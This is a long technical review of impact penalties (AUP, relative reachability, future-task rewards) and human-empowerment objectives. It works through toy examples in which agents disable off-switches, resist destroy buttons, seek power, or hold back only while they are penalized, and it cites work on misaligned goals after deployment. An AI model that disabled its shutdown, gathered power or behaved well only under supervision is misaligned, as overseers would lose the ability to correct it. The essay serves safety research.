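An absolute penalty is not enough if the agent looks only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues explain why with a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on, which gives a reward of 1 on every step until shutdown and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250.

Suppose the agent disables the switch on the first of its two steps. The penalty compares this with doing nothing on that step and pursuing the auxiliary goal perfectly from then on, which includes disabling the switch on the second step. Turner and colleagues put the value of doing nothing at γ/(1 − γ), or 249, so the penalty is only 1. (Even that seems too high, since the agent stays on throughout in both cases.) After dividing by the scaling term of 249 and multiplying by the default λ of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.003 of reward, far less than it gains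 by finishing the task.

The one-step comparison would work if the agent waited until the last moment to disable its switch. Doing nothing on the second step leads immediately to shutdown, so it is worth 1, while disabling the switch is worth 250. The penalty is then 249. This gives the agent a reason to disable the switch early, while it could still put off doing so.

Rollouts close this gap. The designer simulates the agent disabling the switch and then doing nothing, and compares the result with a simulation in which it does nothing from the start. The first simulation ends with the agent still on and a value of 250, and the second ends with it off and a value of 0. The penalty is now 250 even if the agent acts on the first step. Turner and colleagues' planning agents used such simulations and passed, provided that the penalty counted gains and used an inaction baseline.

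Whether the agent passes still depends on the penalty weight, λ. With the original scaling, the rollout penalty for disabling the switch is about λ. Reaching the goal adds another penalty of λ because it ends the episode. The total reward for disabling the switch and finishing the task is therefore roughly 1 − 2λ, or −0.34 at the default setting. If the designer lowered λ below one half to get more work out of the agent, this total would become positive and the agent would disable its switch.

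Rollouts also need a model of the environment. The AUP agent in SafeLife had no model and used the one-step comparison. This is the version of the penalty that researchers have scaled up furthest, and it fails in Correction.

### The cost of penalizing gains

An absolute penalty can't distinguish an agent that saves itself from one that improves something people want improved. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it can impede desirable change more than a decrease-only penalty does. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent in a chemical plant that discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. People would want the agent to do this, but an impact penalty discourages it.

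AUP's original scaling can make this worse. The penalty for losing ability on one step is at most λ, which an agent incurs if it loses all its auxiliary value. Penalties for gains have no such limit, because AUP divides them by the auxiliary value of doing nothing, which may be very small. Suppose a fire will destroy a workshop unless a robot puts it out now. If doing nothing would leave the robot with a tenth of its auxiliary value, saving the workshop incurs a penalty of 9λ, whereas burning down an intact workshop would incur at most λ.

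A designer could exempt a list of useful gains, but then she would again be specifying what matters. She could also switch to a decrease-only penalty, but that would give the agent no reason to leave its off-switch alone.

### An agent that will learn its goal later

The usual argument for impact penalties is that the agent should remain able to pursue the correct goal once its designer works out what that is. In 2022, Turner and colleagues formalized this argument as the delayed specification game. A human knows the true reward function, but the agent knows only a probability distribution 𝒟 over the possibilities and can't learn more until the human reveals the true one at a random time. From then on, the agent pursues it perfectly.

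Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who might wait within easy reach of many likely passengers. Similarly, the staff of an empty restaurant don't know what the next customer will order, so they prepare for a range of orders.

Suppose the human has the same probability p of revealing the goal at every step, so the agent waits 1/p steps on average. Turner and colleagues recommend this assumption when the designer knows only the average delay. It also simplifies the problem, because the best action then depends only on the current state and not on how long the agent has been waiting. They prove that, until the human reveals the goal, the agent does best by maximizing the reward

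$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,V^*_{\mathcal D}(s),$$

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over the possible goals, and V*_𝒟(s) is its average optimal value. While the goal remains hidden, the agent can only collect reward that is good on average. Once the human reveals the goal, what counts is how well the agent can pursue it from wherever it happens to be.

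If the human is likely to take a very long time, p is close to zero and the agent maximizes average reward. But optimal values can be much larger than the reward for a single step, so even a small p can matter. With γ = 0.996 and an average wait of 100 steps, p is 0.01. If a state raises average optimal value by 25 (a tenth of the maximum), each step the agent spends there adds as much to its objective as about 0.25 of extra average reward.

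If every state has the same average reward, the first term no longer affects the agent's choices. Turner and colleagues prove that a policy is then best if and only if it maximizes the agent's expected discounted POWER at the time the human reveals the goal. Average rewards are equal across states if rewards are independent and uniformly random, as they are for AUP in the small grids. If γ is 1, the result holds whatever the average rewards are. At least in this model, an agent whose only objective is to serve a goal it doesn't yet know therefore seeks power.

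### The same values with the opposite sign

The agent's objective can also be written in a form that looks much like AUP. Turner and colleagues show that the agent can equally well maximize

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\mathbb E\big[V^*_{\mathcal D}(s_i^{\varnothing})\big] - V^*_{\mathcal D}(s_i)\Big),$$

where s_i is the state at step i and s_i^∅ is the state the agent would be in by then if it had done nothing from the start. The average reward replaces the designer's task reward, and p/(1 − p) replaces λ. An agent that expects to learn its goal soon should give more weight to keeping its options open.

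But this formula doesn't take an absolute value. If the agent's average value is lower than it would be if the agent had done nothing, the difference counts against the agent, and if it is higher, the difference counts in its favour.

The baseline also doesn't affect how policies rank here. The agent can't change what would have happened if it had done nothing, so subtracting that value lowers every policy's score by the same amount. The choice of baseline matters so much in relative reachability and AUP because they compare each goal with the baseline separately, then either discard the gains or count them as losses. They have to do this before averaging over the goals.

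Suppose the human will reveal, at random, one of the four possible goals of the robot in the earlier example. If the robot does nothing, it can achieve two of the four, so it has a 0.5 chance of being able to achieve the one revealed. If it presses the button to keep both doors open, it can achieve any of them. Pressing the button therefore adds 0.5, which is a gain in the game but a penalty under AUP.

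Breaking the vase for no benefit counts as a loss of 0.25 under both objectives. They differ when the robot uses the vase to wedge open the storeroom door. The robot can still achieve two of the four goals, so the swap counts as no loss in the game, but AUP penalizes it by 0.5. The game's result is right if the four goals are equally likely. A designer who worries that her distribution over goals might be wrong has some reason to prefer a penalty like AUP's, which doesn't let gaining the storeroom offset losing the vase.

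### Scoring AUP by the game

Turner and colleagues used this game to score AUP agents in their experiment on unseen goals, described earlier. AUP's average advantage over an unpenalised agent was 15.59 in Options but almost zero in Damage.

This experiment shows that AUP can do well by the game's standard, but not that it is the best method by that standard. It compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty. A comparison with an agent trained on the game's own objective would have been a harder test, and would have shown how much AUP gives up by avoiding gains. Turner and colleagues say that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game, and that choosing a baseline and deciding how to count gains remain "more of an art than a science".

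Turner and colleagues also tested a version of AUP without the absolute value, and it behaved exactly as AUP did. This is puzzling if their formula is taken literally, because it subtracts the average change in value from the reward, so an agent that lost value would earn a bonus. Such an agent ought to have wedged the crate in the corner, and it would also have had a reason to switch itself off if it could. But they describe the formula as a penalty for changes in average optimal value, which suggests that they may have taken the absolute value after averaging instead of dropping it. If so, the result makes sense and implies that few goals gained value while others lost it, so averaging cancelled little.

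Neither grid has an off-switch, and the human reveals the goal at step ten whatever the agent does, so the experiment does not test agents that could gain power by avoiding correction.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from nearly the same model. The agent has a current task, and after it will come an unknown second task in the same environment. Breaking the vase is bad because the second task might be to put flowers in it. The method therefore adds an auxiliary reward for being able to do the second task:

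$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V^*_i(s).$$

Each future task i is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability of that task, and V*_i(s) is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach that state from s. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. D(s) is the probability that the current task ends now, which is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ everywhere else, because the method treats discounting as a constant chance that the task will stop. Turner and colleagues note that the method is approximately a special case of their game.

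This reward is an average of optimal values, so the agent earns more by gaining options as well as by keeping them. It therefore has the same reason to interfere as the agent that takes the sushi off the belt. In an interview on AXRP (2021), Krakovna gives the example of an agent that takes away a person's sandwich to keep it available for other uses.

The incentive to interfere doesn't require an unusual set of future tasks. The paper works through an abstract world with two states. If the agent does nothing, the first state turns into the second and can't turn back, but the agent can also act to stay in the first. To apply this to the sandwich, let the first state be the one in which it is uneaten and the second the one in which the person has eaten it. Call the probabilities that the future task will require each state F₀ and F₁. Keeping the sandwich uneaten gives the higher auxiliary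 reward whenever

$$F_0 > (1-\gamma)\,F_1.$$

With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes if a task that needs the sandwich uneaten is more than a hundredth as likely as one that needs it eaten.

To remove this incentive, the method imagines a second agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode. Both agents then set out for the same future goal, and the real agent receives the reward only when both have arrived. In a deterministic environment, the value of a future task is therefore the smaller of the two agents' values:

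$$V^*_i(s,s') = \min\big(V^*_i(s),\,V^*_i(s')\big),$$

where s′ is the state of the agent that did nothing. If the person would have eaten the sandwich by default, the second agent can never reach a state with an uneaten sandwich. That future task is then worth nothing to the real agent, even if it has taken the sandwich and could complete the task easily. The paper proves that, in deterministic environments, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than doing nothing.

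Experiments in the Sushi grid support this. Without the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode when it used the exact version of the method, and in 64% of episodes when it used a version with a small neural network. Adding the baseline reduced these rates to 0% and 5%. In the other grids, it did not change the number of side effects.

Taking the smaller value has the same effect as a decrease-only penalty. The agent loses reward when it can do less than if it had done nothing, and gets no credit when it can do more. In the example with four goals, the future-task reward without a baseline favours pressing the button. Adding the baseline makes the robot indifferent, while AUP gives it a reason not to press the button. All three methods use the same optimal values for the same goals.

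The baseline therefore probably doesn't protect the off-switch, although the paper doesn't test this. If shutdown is the default, the second agent can't complete any future task, so the real agent neither gains nor loses auxiliary reward by staying on. It will then disable the switch if the current task gives it any reason to.

Chance makes the baseline harder to define. In another of the paper's examples, a person enters the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. To do both, the agent has to know what would have happened on this occasion, not how often the vase breaks on average. A simulator can replay the same random events, but the paper gives no way to do this in the real world.

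### Staying useful and staying correctable

An agent preparing for an unknown later goal should gain options, because it might need any of them. But if people are to be able to correct the agent, it should not gain the option of avoiding correction. The delayed specification game leaves this conflict out, because the human reveals the goal at a time the agent can't influence. In the game, the agent can gain any amount of power without risking that the human will be unable to redirect it.

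Adding the timer from Correction to the game reveals an incentive to avoid shutdown that this assumption hides. The human still reveals the goal on schedule if the agent disables the switch, so the agent can pursue whichever goal that turns out to be. If it lets itself be switched off, it can't pursue any of them. When average rewards are equal, the best policy is therefore to disable the switch.

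Turner and colleagues warn that maximizing POWER may be a bad idea when the agent shares its environment with people, because the agent might stop them from correcting it so that it can pursue its current objective. They add that an agent that goes too far away could become hard to reach and correct, even if it doesn't intend to escape.

The off-switch game, an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, links usefulness and correction more closely. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains, the agent in this game is uncertain about its objective and treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would be bad, so it keeps the switch as a source of information. But if it can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to stop. The agent in the delayed specification game can get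 that information elsewhere, since it will learn its goal with or without a switch.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a further objection, that the result for the off-switch game holds only if the agent is already trying to maximize the human's utility. Designing such an agent is an open problem. The same objection applies to the delayed specification game, where the agent switches to the true goal as soon as it learns what that goal is. An agent that will keep pursuing its first reward function has no reason to take the human's later goal into account. AUP doesn't need this assumption, because it penalizes the agent for escaping shutdown whatever the task reward is. But a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty.

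Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, separates the two aims and ranks them. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact and do its task. The weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh a significant violation of a higher-priority objective, provided the task reward has a known limit. In the one-step version, the agent can disable the switch and act, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. It gets +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the others, and Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to wait.

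The low-impact objective is a form of AUP, but the agent doesn't rely on it to accept correction. The one-step version also compares the situation's scores under the auxiliary goals before and after the agent acts, rather than optimal values. The designer can include an auxiliary goal that checks whether the off-switch works, but the average of such scores doesn't necessarily measure power.

Nayebi's ranking settles the conflict in favour of correction, but the low-impact objective still penalizes gains and losses alike, so a large improvement counts against the agent as much as equally large damage does. A designer using ordinary AUP could make such an improvement worthwhile by raising the task reward, but she can't do this under the ranking. The proof that the agent waits doesn't guarantee that its work will be useful. To guarantee that, Nayebi has to assume, among other things, that the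 human switches the agent off whenever its proposed action looks worse than stopping.

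## Whose abilities are measured: the agent's or people's

The penalties described so far measure what the agent could achieve, but designers mainly want to protect what people can achieve. These can differ, as when the robot puts the vase on a shelf that its owner can hardly reach. Turner still argues for measuring the agent's abilities, because of how he expects catastrophes to happen. Other researchers make similar estimates of people's abilities and reward the agent for raising those estimates.

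### The case for measuring the agent

In Turner's account, an event has an impact on a person if it changes how well she can get what she wants. To penalize that change directly, a designer would have to locate people in the agent's model of the world and work out their goals. Turner gets around this with a conjecture about unaligned goals, meaning goals whose best policies don't do what people want. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, he suggests that these policies tend to be catastrophic because gaining power helps the agent achieve its goal. Suppose a very capable agent's goal is to make paperclips. Money, computers and factories would help it do that, as they help with almost anything else, and people lose whatever the agent takes, even if it isn't trying to harm them.

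Turner then argues that if agents cause catastrophes because they benefit from power, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. The designer can therefore measure only the agent's abilities. Under an ideal penalty, the paperclip agent would not copy itself or build lots of factories, but it could still make production a little more efficient. People could still switch it off, since it would have gained no power over them.

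The inference is weaker than it sounds because the conjecture describes only a tendency, and Turner himself lists exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, and an agent whose goal is to hurt people would cause a catastrophe for its own sake. To reason backwards from the conjecture, he needs the claim that every catastrophic optimal policy is catastrophic because of power-seeking, unless the goal is malicious. A commenter in *Human values are complicated and fragile* points out that Turner means this, although the conjecture isn't worded that way.

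Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability work, was not convinced that the conjecture holds. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world. She imagined an AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most people without giving the system any power.

The conjecture also doesn't explain why AUP should prevent ordinary side effects. A SafeLife agent can destroy every green pattern without gaining power over anyone. Turner answers that people can act on a SafeLife level only through the agent, so the agent preserves their abilities by preserving its own. That seems right for SafeLife, but it doesn't apply to the owner of the vase, who acts for herself and can't reach as far as the robot.

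### AUP with the agent's own reward

In 2020, Turner proposed a version of AUP for superhuman agents. He started from a penalty with one auxiliary goal, staying switched on, and changed it in four steps.

1. He replaced the auxiliary goal with the agent's own reward function R. A very capable agent might become much better at its own goal without changing its measured ability to stay on. An agent wants power in order to do better at R, so Turner measured its ability at R directly.
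2. He left out the immediate reward. A penalty on Q-values would charge the agent simply for earning reward. The new version compares only the values of the states that follow.
3. He changed the scaling. Dividing by the value of doing nothing makes the penalty smaller as the agent becomes more powerful. Turner divided instead by what the agent loses if it does nothing for one step and acts optimally afterwards.
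4. He charged only for increases, because a cautious agent will often choose actions that lower its ability to earn R, and he didn't want to discourage it.

The result is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \lambda\,\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)]\big)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

where s_a and s_∅ are the states that follow the action and the no-op. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal and the agent does nothing. Relative reachability charges for losses and ignores gains, and this penalty does the reverse.

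Turner tested it only in Correction, the grid with an off-switch. An agent with the simple one-step version of AUP disables the switch whenever λ is 1 or less. With the new version, it does so only when λ is 0.125 or less, so a much lighter penalty is enough to make it accept shutdown.

A calculation that Turner doesn't give makes this result less encouraging. The only reward in Correction is 1 for reaching the goal. Before the last step, no action earns an immediate reward, so the denominator is γ times the largest gain in value that any action could bring. The best action therefore always incurs a penalty of λ/γ, which is almost exactly λ, whether it disables an off-switch or just takes the agent one square closer to the goal. Over a route with eight such steps, the penalties would total about 8λ, which exceeds the reward of 1 once λ passes 0.125. That value matches Turner's threshold.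 If this is the explanation, an agent with a heavier penalty would also refuse an equally long walk in a grid with no off-switch.

### The dispute over the proposal

Krakovna expected this kind of trouble. She argued that the new penalty sets the task reward against itself, so the agent would either do nothing or optimize its reward, depending on λ. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with Turner. She also suggested a better test, in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should produce the first behaviour at some value of λ, instead of switching between the other two.

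Shah doubted that the idea behind the penalty made sense. Turner had described the aim as optimizing a goal without becoming more able to optimize it. But an agent that plans ahead does things now so that it can do better later. The only exceptions Shah could see were actions that bring immediate reward, and an agent restricted to those would be useless.

Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that this works only because the instruction refers to things people already understand. Even then, he couldn't say whether it would let the manager repair a broken machine, make employees work longer hours or switch to a better source of steel. Turner called these good questions and still thought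 the idea had some merit.

Krakovna's other main objection was that the new version can't prevent side effects even in principle. If the task doesn't involve the vase, breaking it doesn't change the agent's ability at the task, and the penalty would ignore a decrease in that ability even if there were one. Random auxiliary goals have a decent chance of covering outcomes people care about, but the agent's own reward is a poor substitute, because a designer who had specified the right reward wouldn't need a penalty. In the virus laboratory, the penalty would apply to reading biology textbooks, which makes the system better at its task, but not to causing a pandemic.

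Turner agreed that this version was unsuitable for SafeLife but said he was trying to solve a different problem. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will realize that breaking vases gets it into trouble, so it will avoid breaking them as long as people have power over it. He therefore wanted to deal with power first. He also accepted that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped, though he remained slightly more optimistic about using the agent's own reward for superintelligent systems.

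Shah and Krakovna also considered the new penalty a poor proxy for power. Shah asked why limiting an AI system's ability to pursue its own reward should protect people's ability to pursue theirs, given that the two rewards differ. He reasoned that it would if both abilities depended on how much power the system had. He thought keeping that power low would probably work, but didn't believe this penalty would do so unless it was so heavy that the agent did nothing. The earlier algebra supports him, since it linked AUP to POWER by averaging over many goals. A robot whose task has nothing to do with the storeroom could take the storeroom key without incurring a penalty. More generally, any penalty on an agent's own abilities can fail if the agent can limit its own later actions.

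### Agents that count other people's value

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, use other people's values instead. When their agent reaches a final state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here V ranges over the possible value functions of whoever acts next, P(V) is the probability of each, and α₂ is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much they count in the agent's reward. This resembles the reward for future tasks in the previous section, but the value functions belong to others, who have their own abilities and may not act optimally. A robot with this reward would lose some of it by putting the vase out of its owner's reach.

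Their reward counts gains in other people's value as well as losses. A second version counts only losses, by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and the value of the starting state. In their example, several agents want to play with a doll. Under the first version, the agent leaves the doll closer to most of the other agents. Under the second, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

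In one experiment, two agents share a grid and each has to make a box in a factory. Each needs wood, a hammer and the only key. The second agent follows fixed rules, and the first learns with different values of α₂.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
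| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 and the second agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile as soon as α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent gives up another 8 so the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged. A very small α₂ was therefore enough to prevent nearly all the harm, in a grid where the first agent lost little by preventing it and knew exactly what the second agent wanted.

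Outside such a grid, someone has to supply the other people's value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic set of them, and how to compare people whose rewards are on different scales. They also warn that someone could set the caring coefficient so that the agent deliberately reduces other people's wellbeing or ability to act, which would require the same estimates with a negative α₂.

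### Rewarding the agent for people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid guessing what people want by considering a wide range of possible goals, as POWER does. Each goal is a set of states that a person might like the world to be in. Her capability for a goal, C, is the discounted probability that she will reach it, given a model of how she behaves and what the robot will do. Her power, in bits, is

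$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where g ranges over her possible goals and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. They suggest ζ = 2. A person who can choose with certainty among k goals then has log₂ k bits of power.

The exponent ζ gives more weight to goals that can be reached reliably. With ζ = 2, being certain of reaching whichever of two goals one pursues scores 1 bit, while having a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals one pursues scores 0 bits. A plain average over the same four goals, as in POWER, would rate the two situations equally.

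POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal, whereas C allows for people's mistakes, which gives the robot a reason to guard against them. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person picks the wrong option 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formula gives her a capability of 0.89 if the robot obeys her first order and 0.96 if it asks her to confirm once. Asking her to confirm a second time would lower her capability slightly, because of the delay and the chance of another mistake.

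In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of this objective in a small grid. A locked door blocked a person from part of the grid, and only the robot could open it. The robot had no task reward and did not know where the person wanted to go, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

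A robot that maximized its own power might also have fetched the key and opened the door, but it would have had no reason to clear the path afterwards. The experiment therefore shows a difference between rewarding the robot's abilities and rewarding the person's. It was an easy case, though, because there was only one person and the robot had nothing to gain by keeping her dependent on it.

### A language model trained to empower programmers

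In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied empowerment to language models that suggest code. Routine code is predictable, so a programmer has little influence on the rest of the program when she types it. The researchers wanted the assistant to write this code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

To train it, they cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of what came next. They kept the longest continuation that was probable enough and trained the assistant to produce exactly that. This required no feedback from people. In simulations with another language model as the programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same programs without this rule for choosing where to stop.

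Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each without knowing which was which. One had the extra training, and the other was the same underlying model without it, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
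| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The last two rows suggest that participants may have preferred the assistant simply because it interrupted them less and wrote less at a time. The method does produce such an assistant, but a designer could probably get part of the benefit with a stricter length limit. The connection to empowerment is also loose, because the probability of the next piece of text gives only a rough upper limit on how much the programmer's next action can influence the program, and the study didn't measure whether programmers had more control over their work in the long run.

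People's preferences may be a poor guide to what empowers them in the long term. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, concludes that optimizing assistants for short-term satisfaction may inadvertently lead them to undermine users' long-term empowerment.

Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeking agent. They say their own methods don't pose this risk because those methods focus on collaboration with people. The formula for empowering the assistant differs from the one for empowering people only in whose actions enter the calculation.

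### Helping one person at another's expense

If the abilities measured are people's, the designer has to decide which people count. In one example from *Be Considerate*, an agent cares a great deal about the owner of a garden and builds a fence to keep others out, which lowers its own reward by 50. The fence forces a third agent to take a longer path, even though the first agent cares about that agent as much as about itself.

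In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often an assistant that helps one person disempowers another. They generated 400 grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. One version of the assistant maximized the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with that. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

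| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each percentage is the share of grids in which the assistant disempowered the bystander. The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximizing assistant assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

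These figures include failures to help as well as harm, because they compare the assistant with a random one. In one grid, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moves it because the user doesn't need to go there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. With a no-op as the baseline, as in AUP, leaving her there would count as no change.

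Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective in 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered her. Her empowerment rose significantly in 52% of the grids and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The researchers weighted the two people equally and point out that no weighting is obviously correct.

Heitzig and Potham propose a rule that favours whoever has least power. They combine the power I_h of each person h into

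$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The larger ξ is, the more the objective protects the least powerful. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people each have 1 bit of power, meaning one free choice between two options. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice, that person's term rises to 1, so the sum stays above 1 however much power the robot gives the other person, and the robot can't justify the exchange. A plain sum of the two people's bits would allow it as soon as the other person gained more than 1 bit. The objective still needs a list of the people who count, and it doesn't protect a bystander who isn't on the list.

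### Power that depends on the robot

Suppose a robot keeps the only key to the storeroom but opens the door whenever its owner asks. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, the owner has nearly as much power as if she had the key herself, because they calculate her capability from what the robot will actually do. They acknowledge that this can leave people dependent on the robot, and suggest making the robot assume a small probability that it will start to act at random or even to minimize people's power. The robot would then have a reason to hand over the key.

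Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds this concern into the definition of a person's power. He studies an AI system that can only give advice, and he measures the person's power by what she can guarantee whatever the system says. For a given goal, this is the value she gets by choosing her best policy against the worst messages the system could send. He measures the system's power by how far it could move the world from the course it would otherwise take. Unlike the person's measure, which counts only what she can secure, this one counts the ability to destroy things as power.

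He objects to using POWER here because it depends on a distribution over goals, but the person in his model has a single goal. Applied to the storeroom, his measure would not credit the owner with a door that only the robot can open. It would also give the robot little reward for opening the door on request, since a guarantee cannot depend on help that the robot could withhold.

The choice between these measures matters most when people want to get rid of the robot. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person has more power while the robot is helping her, and the robot can disable both a pause button and a destroy button. The robot usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects her to press it too often or considers its help very valuable. It usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such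 a robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

An agent rewarded only for people's power can therefore resist being switched off, just as an agent that maximizes its own power would. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, since the agent resists only when doing so increases total human power by their measure. But that measure counts the robot's future help as part of the person's power. If her power were instead measured by what she could guarantee even against a hostile robot, a working destroy button would add to it, provided the robot couldn't disable the button before she used it.

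## Could training with a penalty teach an agent to seek power?

A trained agent has only learned ways of behaving that earned reward in training, so it may not pursue exactly what its reward describes. Two agents that earned the same reward may behave differently later. A penalty might therefore have effects that its formula doesn't show. An agent penalized over millions of steps for changes in its abilities might learn a good deal about how to change them.

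### Estimate, representation and motivation

A designer can compute a penalty from a value estimate outside the agent, whether or not the agent's own network represents the same information. Even if the network does represent it, the agent may have no tendency to raise the value, just as a driver can know her speed without liking to drive fast.

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues kept the estimate outside the agent by freezing the auxiliary network and training a new policy that did not receive its output. The policy learned only from the reward minus the penalty, so it had to infer anything about its abilities from that one number per step.

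An agent that had learned only to predict that number couldn't tell which action gained the most, which it would need to know to seek power. An absolute penalty measures the size of a change but not its direction. In the earlier example with four goals, it is 0.5 both for swapping the vase for the storeroom and for opening both rooms, although only opening both rooms raises the average value. A decrease-only penalty is 0 for opening both rooms, the same as for doing nothing.

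The policy might still learn the direction indirectly. The simplest way for a network to predict penalties on unfamiliar levels may be to estimate what the agent can do before and after an action and compare the two. But the default SafeLife agent had a single auxiliary goal, an arbitrary number computed from the screen. Even a perfect copy of the penalty network inside the policy would represent the agent's ability at only that goal, whereas POWER averages ability over many goals.

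The agent that most clearly tended to raise the auxiliary value was the one the researchers had trained to pursue it in the previous stage. If a designer saved computing time by training the task agent from that agent's weights instead of from scratch, the task agent would start with a tendency that the penalty is meant to discourage.

Saxena and Crowley's combined network differs because it learned task values and auxiliary values together. When the penalty and the policy share layers, the agent contains information about gains and losses by design, and the policy only has to use it differently. Turner and colleagues suggested learning the auxiliary values and the penalized policy at the same time, which would make sharing a network more natural. They also suggested learning only the advantage of each action over doing nothing, which would discard the overall level of the values but keep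 the direction of each change.

Sharing doesn't guarantee that the policy can use the information well. In simulated tasks with cubes, *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) compared a description of the goal learned for estimating values with one learned together with the policy. The value estimates were reliable, mostly rising along the best path to the goal, but the description learned for them was not the best one for choosing actions.

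If an agent stores its values in a table, a penalty should have no lasting effect once it is removed. The original AUP agent kept its auxiliary tables separate from the table it used to choose its best action. If the designer removes the penalty and continues training for long enough, Q-learning converges to the same values as if there had never been a penalty. A lasting tendency to seek power would have to come from how a neural network generalizes, or from later training too short to overwrite the earlier values.

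### Reasons for concern

An agent that can predict how its actions change its abilities has learned part of what it needs to gather options. This could matter if the designer later removes the penalty, perhaps because it slows the agent down, or trains the agent further with a reward that favours having more options.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) shows that an exploration bonus in a theoretical model of an ideal agent can be read as a form of empowerment. The bonus leads the agent to prefer regions where it has more control, even if that control brings no external reward. Exploration bonuses are common in training, so a designer could reward an agent for gathering options without intending to.

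An agent might also learn to hold back only while a penalty applies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with misaligned goals would follow human preferences only while it expected supervisors to penalize it for doing otherwise, and would seek power more directly after deployment. This argument is about agents far more capable than any in SafeLife, and it assumes they have misaligned goals. A simpler agent could show a weaker version of the same pattern. The SafeLife agent first learned its task with almost no penalty, and later training may have suppressed its careless habits without erasing them.

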